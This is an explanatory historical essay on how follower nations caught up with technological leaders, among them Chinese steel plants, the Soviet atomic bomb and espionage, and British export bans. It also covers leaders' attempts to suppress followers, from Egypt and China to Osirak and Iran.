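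Almost everything was late. Soviet factories couldn't make the machinery fast enough, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of it. Many of the experts had to learn to use the new equipment before they could teach anyone, and then wait for their translators to learn Chinese. In the meantime, plants started work with old Chinese equipment. In July 1960, after a political quarrel, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then, 98 of the steel plants had received both machinery and training, 91 only machinery, and 115 neither.

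Three Chinese plants designed as copies of the same works in Volgograd illustrate how little merit had to do with which plants received Soviet equipment and training. Baotou and Tangshan received their blast furnaces in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one meant for Taiyuan. Soviet experts arrived in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. An American economist who visited in the early 1960s found that Baotou was making high-quality steel. At Tangshan, workers were copying Soviet designs without understanding them and scrapping much of what they made. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

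Giorcelli and Li found that, before the transfers, the three groups of plants did not differ significantly in output, productivity, workforce or distance from coal, and had been growing at similar rates. Their estimates for steel output follow.

| Comparison | After 2 years | After 7 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery only, compared with neither | No significant difference | +12.0% | Effect fading out | No significant difference |
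| Machinery and training, compared with machinery only | +7.9% | Still growing | +19.1% | +48.7% |

Machinery alone gave a plant an advantage for less than twenty years, while the benefit of training kept growing for forty. Plants that received training made more steel than the others with similar numbers of workers and amounts of iron and coke.

Some of the gains came from simple changes. Soviet experts showed plants how to test the chemical composition of molten iron in two minutes instead of fifty, so workers could correct a bad batch before it was made into steel. They also taught regular maintenance, which reduced breakdowns.

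The larger difference came when the Soviet equipment became obsolete in the late 1960s. By then, China was cut off from the Soviet Union and the West. Plants with trained engineers developed a newer steelmaking process themselves and were much more likely to replace their Soviet furnaces with modern ones. Plants that had received only machinery were no more likely to do this than plants that had received nothing. The trained plants also ran their own schools for technicians, which was especially useful during the Cultural Revolution, when most advanced education in China had stopped.

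This is probably the most reliable of the four studies because the delays were so close to random. The Soviet experts took their documents with them when they left in 1960, but the people they had trained kept their knowledge. For a follower that expects to lose access to the leader, the lesson is that people who understand a technology are worth more than the latest equipment, because they can build the next generation of it.

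The study has several limits, though. No group of plants got training without machinery, so we don't know how trained engineers would have done with only the old Chinese equipment. Managers in the planned economy also had reasons to exaggerate their figures, although Giorcelli and Li argue that the steel industry's internal reports were more reliable than published statistics. Finally, the study compares Chinese plants with one another rather than with the best plants abroad. Trained plants exported about a third more steel to Western countries after China opened up, which suggests that their quality was good by international standards but doesn't show how much of the gap they had closed.

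A plant's success did not always carry over to the surrounding area either. Giorcelli and Li cite another study in which the counties that hosted the 156 Projects were well ahead of similar counties in the 1980s but had lost that advantage by 2010, partly because they had specialized too much.

### How the leaders behaved

The four studies isolate different conditions, and the leaders treated the followers differently in each.

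| Case | What varied | Condition tested | What the leader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meiji Japan | Technical books in the local language | Access to knowledge, combined with the capacity to absorb it | Sold machines and allowed its experts to teach |
| East Germany | Amount of stolen information | Access to knowledge | Restricted exports |
| Napoleonic France | Exposure to British goods | Time to gain experience without competition | Fought a war with France but left most of its mills standing |
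| Chinese steel plants | Machinery and training | Material inputs and absorptive capacity | Supplied both, then withdrew |

None of these followers had to build its industry under a leader that was both able and willing to destroy it. West Germany and its allies could not have bombed East German factories without risking war with the Soviet Union. When the Soviet Union fell out with China, it stopped helping but left the furnaces in place. In the illustrative model of suppression based on Nelson and Phelps, these leaders reduced f, the speed of learning, but d, the share of technology destroyed each year, stayed close to zero.

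The Chinese study mentions one case of large-scale removal of equipment, although it isn't a natural experiment. After the Second World War, the Soviet army dismantled many of the factories that Japan had built in Manchuria and shipped the machinery home. By 1946, the region had lost between 50 and 100 percent of its steelmaking capacity. Some Japanese engineers stayed, most of them until about 1953, and helped restart production and train young Chinese staff. This fits the idea that knowledge is harder to destroy than equipment. But the Soviet army took the machinery once and then left. A leader determined to keep Manchuria from recovering could have returned to remove the replacement machinery and the engineers.

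## How the Soviet Union ended the American atomic monopoly

The Soviet atomic bomb is probably the best-known case of a follower catching up against the leader's wishes. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. During that time, the American government kept the design secret and tried to control the world's uranium, but it never attacked the Soviet programme. The case therefore shows what a capable follower can do when the leader hinders it but does not go to war.

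### From prewar physics to a crash programme

Soviet physicists were close to the frontier before the war. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes strong institutes in Leningrad, Moscow and Kharkov, one of which had Europe's first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles. At the end of 1938, German chemists discovered that uranium atoms can split, and Soviet physicists began to study whether one splitting atom could set off others in a chain reaction. By 1941, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium. Physicists in Britain had made the same breakthrough only a year earlier, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

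The German invasion in June 1941 stopped this work. The institutes moved east, and Igor Kurchatov, the leading Soviet nuclear physicist, turned to protecting ships from magnetic mines. Another physicist, Georgi Flerov, noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped publishing about splitting uranium. He concluded that all three countries were working on a bomb, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to say so.

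Spies were reporting the same thing. Stalin approved a research project in September 1942, and Kurchatov took charge of it early the next year. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) puts the wartime effort at about twenty physicists and a small staff. By April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. Two months later, the American programme, the Manhattan Project, employed more than 125,000 people, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

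This changed after the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later, Stalin put the programme under a committee with almost unlimited powers, led by Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the west of the country.

An atomic bomb can use uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is extremely expensive to separate from the rest. Plutonium forms from natural uranium inside a nuclear reactor, and chemists can then extract it. The Soviet Union pursued both, but plutonium was ready first. Kurchatov started an experimental reactor on 25 December 1946, with 45 tons of uranium and about 400 tons of very pure graphite to keep the chain reaction going. He originally promised a bomb for 1947, but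 the date slipped repeatedly, partly because a reactor built to produce plutonium broke down and stood idle for a year. The device tested in 1949 was essentially a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose that design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

These dates allow a rough comparison of the two programmes.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
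|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | September 1942 | August 1945 | 35 months |
| First reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 48 months |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |

Most of the final lag came from starting late. Once fully committed, the Soviet Union took 48 months to test a bomb, compared with 34 for the United States, even though it had stolen plans and knew that the bomb would work. Both countries took a little over two and a half years to get from their first reactor to their first test. So the advantages of backwardness did not make the Soviet Union faster than the United States, though they may have kept it from being much slower.

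### Proof that a bomb would work

The first of the six conditions for catching up is proof that the technology can be built. Ord thinks the feasibility of the bomb was one of the most important secrets. Before 1945, nobody knew within a factor of ten what a bomb would cost. A British government committee code-named MAUD estimated in 1941 that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than forty times as much. Ord compares the decision to build a bomb to an auction in which every bidder pays and only those who bid enough get anything. A government that spent too little would lose what it had spent and have no bomb.

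A spy sent a summary of the MAUD report to Moscow in the autumn of 1941, but the Soviet government did not act on it for about a year. The German army was approaching the city, and a weapon that might be ready in several years was of little use. Beria also suspected the reports were a trick. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes an intelligence officer who recalled that Beria feared the enemy wanted to draw the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on something hopeless.

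Hiroshima ended these doubts and gave Stalin a much stronger motive to build a bomb, since he expected the Americans to use theirs to pressure him. Both effects were certainly important, though it is hard to say which mattered more. As late as May 1945, when Soviet leaders already had detailed reports on the Manhattan Project, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people for the laboratory.

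### Spies and the Smyth Report

The second condition is access to knowledge, and the Soviet Union stole a great deal of it, 10,000 typewritten pages by one Soviet estimate. The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British programme who moved to the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. He described in detail the plutonium implosion bomb, in which carefully shaped explosives crush a ball of plutonium until it detonates. David Greenglass, a machinist at the laboratory, described the explosives.

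Many of the atomic spies were communists or sympathizers, and the Soviet Union was an American ally until the end of the war. Ord reports that recruiters found appeals to the good of the world more effective than payment. These circumstances were unusual, but Ord expects spying to work well in future too. He thinks the key ideas of an AI company as secure as Los Alamos would leak within roughly two months to two years.

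The Americans also published some of the knowledge themselves. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected that scientists returning to their universities would talk, so he commissioned an official account, the Smyth Report, to establish what they were free to discuss. It came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and described how the Americans had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium, but left out implosion.

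By then the Soviet Union knew most of this, so the report was useful mainly for checking what its spies had said. The first edition did mistakenly include a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can shut a reactor down. The Americans removed the sentence from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realized that the problem was important.

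### The ability to use what the spies sent

Absorptive capacity, the third condition, was the Soviet Union's great strength. When Kurchatov first read the intelligence in late 1942, he recognized that good physicists had written the British report and that a bomb was more feasible than he had thought. He could not reveal his source to his colleagues, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings, and many of them credited him with remarkable intuition. They then had to redo the work themselves.

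Soviet physicists combined a hint from a spy with their own skill to solve a problem in reactor design. In 1940, they considered only an even mixture of uranium and graphite and correctly calculated that it would not work with natural uranium, so reactors seemed out of reach. In March 1943, a spy reported that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. The Soviet physicists reconsidered and, Ord says, almost immediately found the solution of spacing lumps of uranium apart within the graphite.

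But even good physicists can overlook freely available information. In 1940, an American journal published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Soviet scientists didn't recognize the article's importance until spies told them about plutonium three years later. In the same journal, Soviet physicists published measurements showing that graphite was suitable for reactors, but German scientists, who had wrongly ruled it out, never discovered their mistake.

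The Soviet Union also hired German specialists and skilled workers. About 300 were there by the end of 1948, according to Shamberg. They worked mostly on uranium, and Soviet officials kept them away from the design of the bomb.

### How much time spying saved

The usual estimate is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History estimates six months to two years. Carnegie Quarterly reports that without intelligence, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, which implies that spying saved roughly one and a half to three years.

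These estimates are counterfactual, so the reasons matter more than the numbers. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord cites, estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union two years. His main reason is that it learned about plutonium from spies in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned about it in August 1945, presumably from the Smyth Report. For most of those 29 months, however, Kurchatov had a few dozen people and almost no uranium. Knowing about plutonium helped him plan, but he couldn't have built a reactor much sooner than he did.

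The implosion design was probably worth more. Ord doubts that the Americans could have finished it during the war without three exceptional experts, and the Soviet Union received the result in detail. Even so, the saving had a limit. A uranium-235 bomb needs no implosion, because it simply fires one piece of uranium into another. Soviet plants produced their first highly enriched uranium in 1951. If they had kept to the same schedule, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb around then even if it had never solved implosion. (Spies had helped with enrichment too, so this is only approximate.)

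Espionage therefore seems to have saved the Soviet Union about one to two years. Without spies, the lag might have been five or six years instead of four. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union would have succeeded anyway because of the quality of its physicists, who had made much of the theoretical progress by 1941 and later developed a hydrogen bomb largely by themselves.

### Labour, money and uranium

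The Soviet Union was weakest on the fourth condition, material inputs, though it could supply labour. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were involved in the programme in 1951. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 looked for it or mined it in the Soviet Union, more than 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants. The first test was two years earlier, so fewer people than this built the first bomb.

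Many of the workers were prisoners. Beria controlled the labour camps as well as the atomic programme, and he used prisoners for construction and for some of the most dangerous jobs. Managers and scientists feared being imprisoned too. Holloway repeats a story, which he doubts, that Beria listed the punishment each scientist would receive if the test failed, and that those marked for the most severe punishments later received the highest honours.

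Uranium was much harder to find. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore, and they meant to keep it from others. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium for a bomb. Their mines in Central Asia had only 565 workers in April 1945, and donkeys and camels carried the ore down from the Pamir Mountains.

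The Soviet Union solved the immediate problem with uranium from Germany. In May 1945, Khariton and another physicist went there with a Soviet mission and found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov later said this saved a year in building the first reactor. In 1946, the Soviet Union found large uranium deposits in the Ore Mountains of Soviet-occupied eastern Germany.

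*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that some of the ore the Soviet Union used contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while high-grade ore contained at least 50 percent. To get a ton of uranium from this poor ore, miners had to dig up 25 to 50 times as much as they would have with 50 percent ore. This helps explain why half of the programme's workers were mining or prospecting. In Gerschenkron's terms, the Soviet Union substituted forced labour and occupied territory for good ore.

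The Americans tried to suppress rivals by force as well as by buying up uranium. At the end of the war, their troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to become Soviet. Groves also ordered the bombing of a plant north of Berlin that made uranium metal for the German atomic programme. The plant's leading expert, Nikolaus Riehl, still knew how to build another, and he then went to the Soviet Union and helped set up uranium production there.

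These efforts probably delayed the Soviet Union, but nobody has a good estimate of how long. They failed because uranium is fairly common in low-grade ores, so a government willing to pay enough can find it. An input that only the leader could make would be much harder to replace.

### A frontier that kept moving

The fifth condition is that the frontier moves slowly enough for a latecomer to reach it. By the time the Soviet Union reached the American position of July 1945, the United States had advanced further. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. By 1953 it had about 1,000. Holloway says the Soviet arsenal was about a tenth the size of the American one in 1954 and probably stayed near that proportion for most of the decade.

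The Soviet Union was only a few years behind the United States in technology but had far fewer bombs. This mattered less than it would have with most weapons, because even a few atomic bombs can destroy several cities. But Stalin didn't feel safe after the 1949 test, since the Soviet Union needed until the end of 1951 to build even a handful of bombs that aircraft could deliver.

### What American intelligence expected

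Whether the Americans attacked the Soviet programme depended partly on how urgent they thought the problem was. Their analysts repeatedly estimated when the first Soviet bomb would be ready.

| Date of forecast | Earliest date | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but probably not before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
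| July 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | Not stated here | Mid-1953 |

Steury quotes the first two forecasts. The third is from the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman that calls a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible". Burr (2009) cites the last forecast, which came three weeks after the Soviet test.

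Steury attributes the failure less to any single mistake than to a general inability to piece the evidence together. Part of the problem was that the analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and were confident that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, despite good evidence against this. In 1947, an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium this pure had no plausible use except to make uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough to make about 60 tons of uranium. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have that much ore and kept their forecast.

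By July 1949 American analysts had raised their estimate of the Soviet Union's uranium considerably. A State Department note on that month's forecast put the accumulated stock at 1,325 to 2,150 tons of oxide, with the lower figure more likely. Even the lower figure represented about twice the 500 tonnes of uranium that the American plutonium programme had used to make its first bombs. According to the note, there were no rumours, even poor-quality ones, of the Soviet Union making or importing graphite pure enough for a reactor, although Kurchatov's graphite reactor had by then been running for two and a half years.

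American experience seems to have been a reasonable timetable for the Soviet bomb, although Steury thinks that the analysts were also wrong to use it. In June 1947, they assumed that the Soviet Union had just reached the stage of the first American reactor and would then progress as fast as the United States had, which gave January 1950 as the earliest date for a bomb. Had they known that the Soviet reactor started in December 1946, the same calculation would have given July 1949, one month before the actual test. That accuracy would have been partly luck, since stolen designs sped the Soviet Union up while reactor trouble slowed it down. But the analysts' larger mistake was not knowing how far the Soviet Union had already got.

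The CIA was reluctant to admit how badly its forecast had missed. Its *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (October 1949) compares the date of the Soviet test with mid-1950, which the agency had forecast as the earliest possible date, but omits its most likely date, mid-1953. The agency's director told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months", and the committee's chairman then read out the 1953 date.

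A government that expects its rival to have a bomb in 1953 has little reason to risk a war in 1948. Tight security thus helped protect the Soviet programme in a way its leaders may not have fully appreciated.

### Why the United States did not enforce its monopoly

The United States first tried to control atomic weapons by agreement. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which American officials and advisers produced in March 1946, proposed that an international authority own or manage the most dangerous atomic activities. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. Under the Baruch Plan, no great power could veto punishment for countries that broke the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and refused to give up its veto.

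By the end of the year there was little chance of agreement. The plan asked the Soviet Union to stop its programme while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Verification was also a problem. A 1946 paper in the State Department's published records says that no realistic inspection system was in sight, although the alternative was an arms race. Holloway doubts that better diplomacy would have changed the outcome, because Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him.

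The other way to keep the monopoly was war. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war, attacking an enemy before it could strike, became widespread among American planners and influenced their work. Its supporters were often cryptic about it because many Americans believed that their country should never strike first. In April 1950, after the monopoly had ended, a major review of American strategy known as NSC-68 rejected a preventive attack on both moral and military grounds. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the government quickly disowned his remarks.

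The military case was weak. The United States had few bombs and struggled to prepare enough aircraft and crews to deliver them. In May 1949, a committee set up by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe, where American forces had shrunk rapidly since 1945. Destroying only the atomic plants would have required knowing where they all were, and American intelligence knew very little about them.

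Fuchs had told the Soviet Union how few bombs the Americans had. Stalin saw that the Americans were sending their soldiers home and were tired of war, and he did not expect an attack in the late 1940s. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and in 1948 he was willing to blockade West Berlin.

The American advantage became much more dangerous in the mid-1950s. Holloway describes a Russian study which concluded that the United States would not have won a war with the roughly 1,000 atomic bombs it had in 1953. By 1957, its hydrogen bombs could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert, but the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs too by then, so an attack would have been far riskier for the United States.

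The monopoly was therefore never a decisive strategic advantage. The United States could have done enormous damage while it alone had the bomb, but it probably could not have conquered the Soviet Union without more death and destruction than its leaders would accept. We can infer little from this about a front-runner with greater military superiority or fewer scruples.

### The other nuclear powers

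Four countries followed the United States in developing atomic weapons between 1949 and 1964. Ord gives dates for three technologies, adapting a table by Bostrom. The number of years behind the United States is in brackets.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (atomic) bomb | 1945 | 1949 (4) | 1952 (7) | 1960 (15) | 1964 (19) |
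| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | 1952 | 1953 (1) | 1957 (5) | 1968 (16) | 1967 (15) |
| Long-range missile | 1959 | 1960 (1) | 1968 (9) | 1985 (26) | 1971 (12) |

Some of these dates overstate how quickly the followers caught up. The Soviet device of 1953 got most of its power from fission, and the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955, three years after the American one. Britain bought its missiles from the United States, so its 1968 date depended on American willingness to sell to an ally.

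The lags also depend heavily on how much each government wanted the weapon and when it decided to build it. British physicists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union, which had to get much of the same knowledge by spying. China started far behind France but overtook it in hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. China took three years to go from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, while France took eight and the United States seven. A follower's initial distance from the frontier is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take to catch up.

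Like Baumol's sample of sixteen industrial countries, the table includes only countries that succeeded, so it cannot show how often followers succeed. Germany and Japan also had wartime atomic programmes, but both lost the war before they could build a bomb.

The Soviet case alone is an even weaker basis for a general rule. The 49-month lag would have been only about two years if Kurchatov had met his original target, and it might have been five years without the captured uranium, or five or six without spies. The Soviet Union also had advantages that another follower might lack, including a wartime alliance with the leader, sympathizers inside the leader's laboratories, and a dictator who could put hundreds of thousands of people to work on one project.

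The atomic bomb also suited a follower because its basic science was public before the leader had a reason to hide it, the leader had shown that it worked, and a few bombs were enough to make attacking the follower much more dangerous. Matching the leader's whole economy or army would have taken far longer than four years.

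## Leaders that tried to stop a follower

The United States hindered the Soviet atomic programme but decided against a war to stop it. Other leaders have gone further, and a few have succeeded. The cases below run from trade bans to bombing. The delay each leader caused is hard to estimate, because the follower usually had other problems at the same time.

### British bans on artisans and machines

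For more than a century, Britain tried to keep its industrial skills at home. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, describes an act of 1718 that prohibited artisans from going overseas. Parliament later extended the restrictions to machines. According to a notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, it was illegal to export any machine or tool for making cotton, steel or iron goods, or even a model or plan of one. Anyone who sued an offender could keep half of the penalty, which gave ordinary people a reason to report smugglers. Another notice gives a fine of £100 for a ship's captain who knowingly carried forbidden tools.

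Skilled workers left anyway. *A History of Western Society*, a textbook, gives the example of William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter who slipped out of the country and built cotton-spinning machines with his son in what is now Belgium.

In the best-known case, Samuel Slater sailed from England to the United States in 1789 without revealing his trade. He had served an apprenticeship in a mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines, and he carried no machines or drawings that a customs officer could find. Merchants in Rhode Island had already bought copies of English machines but couldn't get them to work properly. Slater built new ones from memory, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton by water power.

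Smugglers got machines out of Britain too. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post prompted by American limits on chip exports to China, notes that they loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even buy insurance. The customs service was too weak to stop them. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the effort, and found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and hard to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity.

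One problem was that British businesses disagreed about the bans. Mill owners wanted to keep machines from foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted to sell to them. In the 1830s, the mathematician Charles Babbage complained in his chapter *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the law sacrificed machine makers to mill owners. *The Industrial Revolution* recounts that politicians who followed Adam Smith also thought it unjust to stop people from moving. Parliament ended the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept the ban on exporting textile machinery until 1843. For those nineteen years, a British engineer could legally go abroad and build a machine that he could not legally ship. Trained people turned out to be worth more than equipment in the Chinese steel plants, so Britain may have given up the more valuable restriction first.

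Nobody knows how long the bans delayed other countries. Arkwright's first water-powered mill opened in 1771, so the Americans lagged by about nineteen years, but a war of independence and a shortage of capital also contributed to the delay. French mill owners mechanized spinning while both bans were in force and France was fighting Britain in the Napoleonic Wars. The bans probably made British technology slower and more expensive to get without keeping it from anyone determined to have it.

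### Egypt's factories and the settlement of 1841

Muhammad Ali, who ruled Egypt from 1805 to 1849, tried to industrialize the country only a few decades after Britain. *Did Muhammad Ali Foster Industrialization in Early 19th Century Egypt?* explains how he paid for it. The state bought cotton and wheat from farmers at low prices and sold them abroad for much more, which worked like an export tax. It spent part of the profit on factories and canals, supplied cheap cotton to its own mills and kept out foreign competitors.

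For a time, Egypt had a large cotton industry. *Egypt's Forgotten Industrial Revolution*, a blog essay, says the country had about thirty cotton mills and 400,000 spindles in 1834, more per person than anywhere outside western Europe and the United States. Egyptian craftsmen made much of the machinery themselves.

In 1838, Britain and the Ottoman Empire, to which Egypt formally belonged, signed a commercial treaty that banned state monopolies and limited import duties to 5 percent. The next year, Muhammad Ali and the Ottoman sultan went to war over Syria, and Muhammad Ali was soon winning. Britain and its allies intervened in 1840, bombarded his positions on the Syrian coast and forced him to withdraw. Under the settlement of 1840–41, his family kept Egypt, but he had to cut his army from more than 100,000 men to 18,000. In 1842, Britain made him apply the commercial treaty.

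This removed several of the factories' supports at once. British merchants could now buy cotton directly from farmers, so the state lost the profit that had financed industry. The mills lost their protection. The army had also been one of their most important customers.

However, the factories were in trouble before any of this took effect. By 1840 their accumulated losses had become unbearable. Muhammad Ali closed many of them during the war to save money, conscripted thousands of their workers, and ordered the closure of any that could not show a profit. Getz says in *Muhammad Ali* that historians still debate why the programme failed.

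Japan industrialized even though treaties with Western powers limited most of its import duties to about 5 percent from 1866 until the end of the century. Low tariffs alone therefore can't explain what happened in Egypt. But Japan kept its army and its tax revenue, and by the 1880s it had far more engineers and technical books than Egypt. Most plausibly, many of the Egyptian mills would have failed anyway, and the settlement took away Egypt's means to try again.

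Britain also probably didn't care much about the mills. It mainly wanted to keep the Ottoman Empire intact and open its markets. Egypt is therefore a weak example of deliberate suppression, but it shows that a leader can ruin a follower's industry without attacking its factories, by taking away the follower's income and army.

### American plans to attack China's nuclear programme

China's leader, Mao Zedong, ordered a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955. The Soviet Union helped at first but withdrew before delivering any of the key parts for a plutonium plant. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how the American government considered stopping China by force.

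President John F. Kennedy took the idea seriously. The head of his arms control agency recalled him wondering aloud whether "kind of an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese plants. His officials asked the Soviet Union to join them in pressuring China, discussed sabotage with the government of Taiwan and prepared plans for air strikes. One plan for a conventional attack would have required many flights, which is probably why the Joint Chiefs of Staff also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

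Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, wrote the most careful analysis. He concluded in April 1964 that destroying China's known plants would "buy some time", perhaps four or five years. He thought China would probably start again, put its new plants underground and improve its air defences, and that it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. An attack would do serious diplomatic harm to the United States, which might not know where all the targets were.

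Johnson was right to worry about the targets. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had, and they watched a suspected reactor at Baotou. The uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium by mid-January 1964, but the analysts thought the plant was unfinished. Baotou was part of the programme, but it made material for the enrichment process. An attack on Baotou that spring would have come too late to stop the first bomb.

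Satellite photographs from early August showed a test tower at Lop Nur in western China. The analysts still expected no test before the end of the year, because they thought China lacked the plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October.

By then the United States had decided not to attack. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' view that it was better to let the test happen than to take unprovoked military action alone. They were still willing to act with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. Johnson was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace and wanted to avoid a wider war in Asia. Burr and Richelson can't say how much the election mattered.

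Robert Johnson had given another reason for restraint in an earlier study. He expected China's leaders to stay cautious and the balance of power to stay much the same, because China would have a few bombs that could not reach the United States, while American bombs could reach China. The American lead was so large that losing the monopoly on force in the region seemed tolerable. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to both presidents, was more worried and remained attracted to using force.

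### Iraq after the Osirak strike

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts a common view that the strike kept Iraq from getting a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium. According to an article on iranians.global, France had also promised to shut the reactor down if it found signs of military use.

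Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* goes further, using several new Iraqi sources. She finds that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. The programme was grossly inefficient, but within ten years it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

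These two effects work in opposite directions, and which is larger depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. The strike may have gained time if Iraq would have turned to weapons later anyway, but it made things worse if Iraq's interest would have remained vague. The Iraqi sources support the second view, although scientists who later worked on a bomb have some reason to present that work as a response to an attack.

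The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak*, an opinion article, defends the strike on different grounds, arguing that even a temporary halt can leave time for something else to go wrong for the follower. In Iraq's case, it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and was defeated by an American-led coalition the next year, but Israel could not have foreseen this in 1981.

The coalition bombed Iraq for weeks without knowing the full extent of the nuclear programme it was trying to destroy. The inspectors who arrived after the war found a much larger programme than they had expected, as The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* recounts. Under the ceasefire, the inspectors removed nuclear material and destroyed equipment, while sanctions made replacements hard to buy. Farley's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* concludes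 that the war effectively ended the programme.

Braut-Hegghammer is less impressed with the following twelve years. In an opinion piece on Iran, she writes that further air strikes on Iraq achieved little, containment crumbled and the overthrow of the government in 2003 was a disaster. Yet after the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Suppression had worked, but the governments responsible did not know this. Inspectors had been absent from late 1998 to late 2002, and the United States and Britain went to war partly because they believed Iraq was rebuilding its weapons.

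### Iran from sabotage to open war

Iran has always denied that it wants nuclear weapons, but its uranium enrichment brought it close to being able to make them. For about fifteen years, its opponents mostly relied on sanctions and covert action. A computer worm damaged its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists. Most outside experts attribute much of the covert action to Israel, with American help on the worm.

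Covert action probably slowed Iran's nuclear program but did not reverse its progress. A 2015 agreement temporarily reversed it by getting Iran to give up most of its enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually resumed its work. In April 2021, days after an explosion at its enrichment plant in Natanz, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

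In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

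Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where this uranium is now. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains how inspectors lost track of it. They stopped work when the bombing began and left by the end of June 2025. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. It agreed to new inspection procedures in September but cancelled the agreement in November. Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

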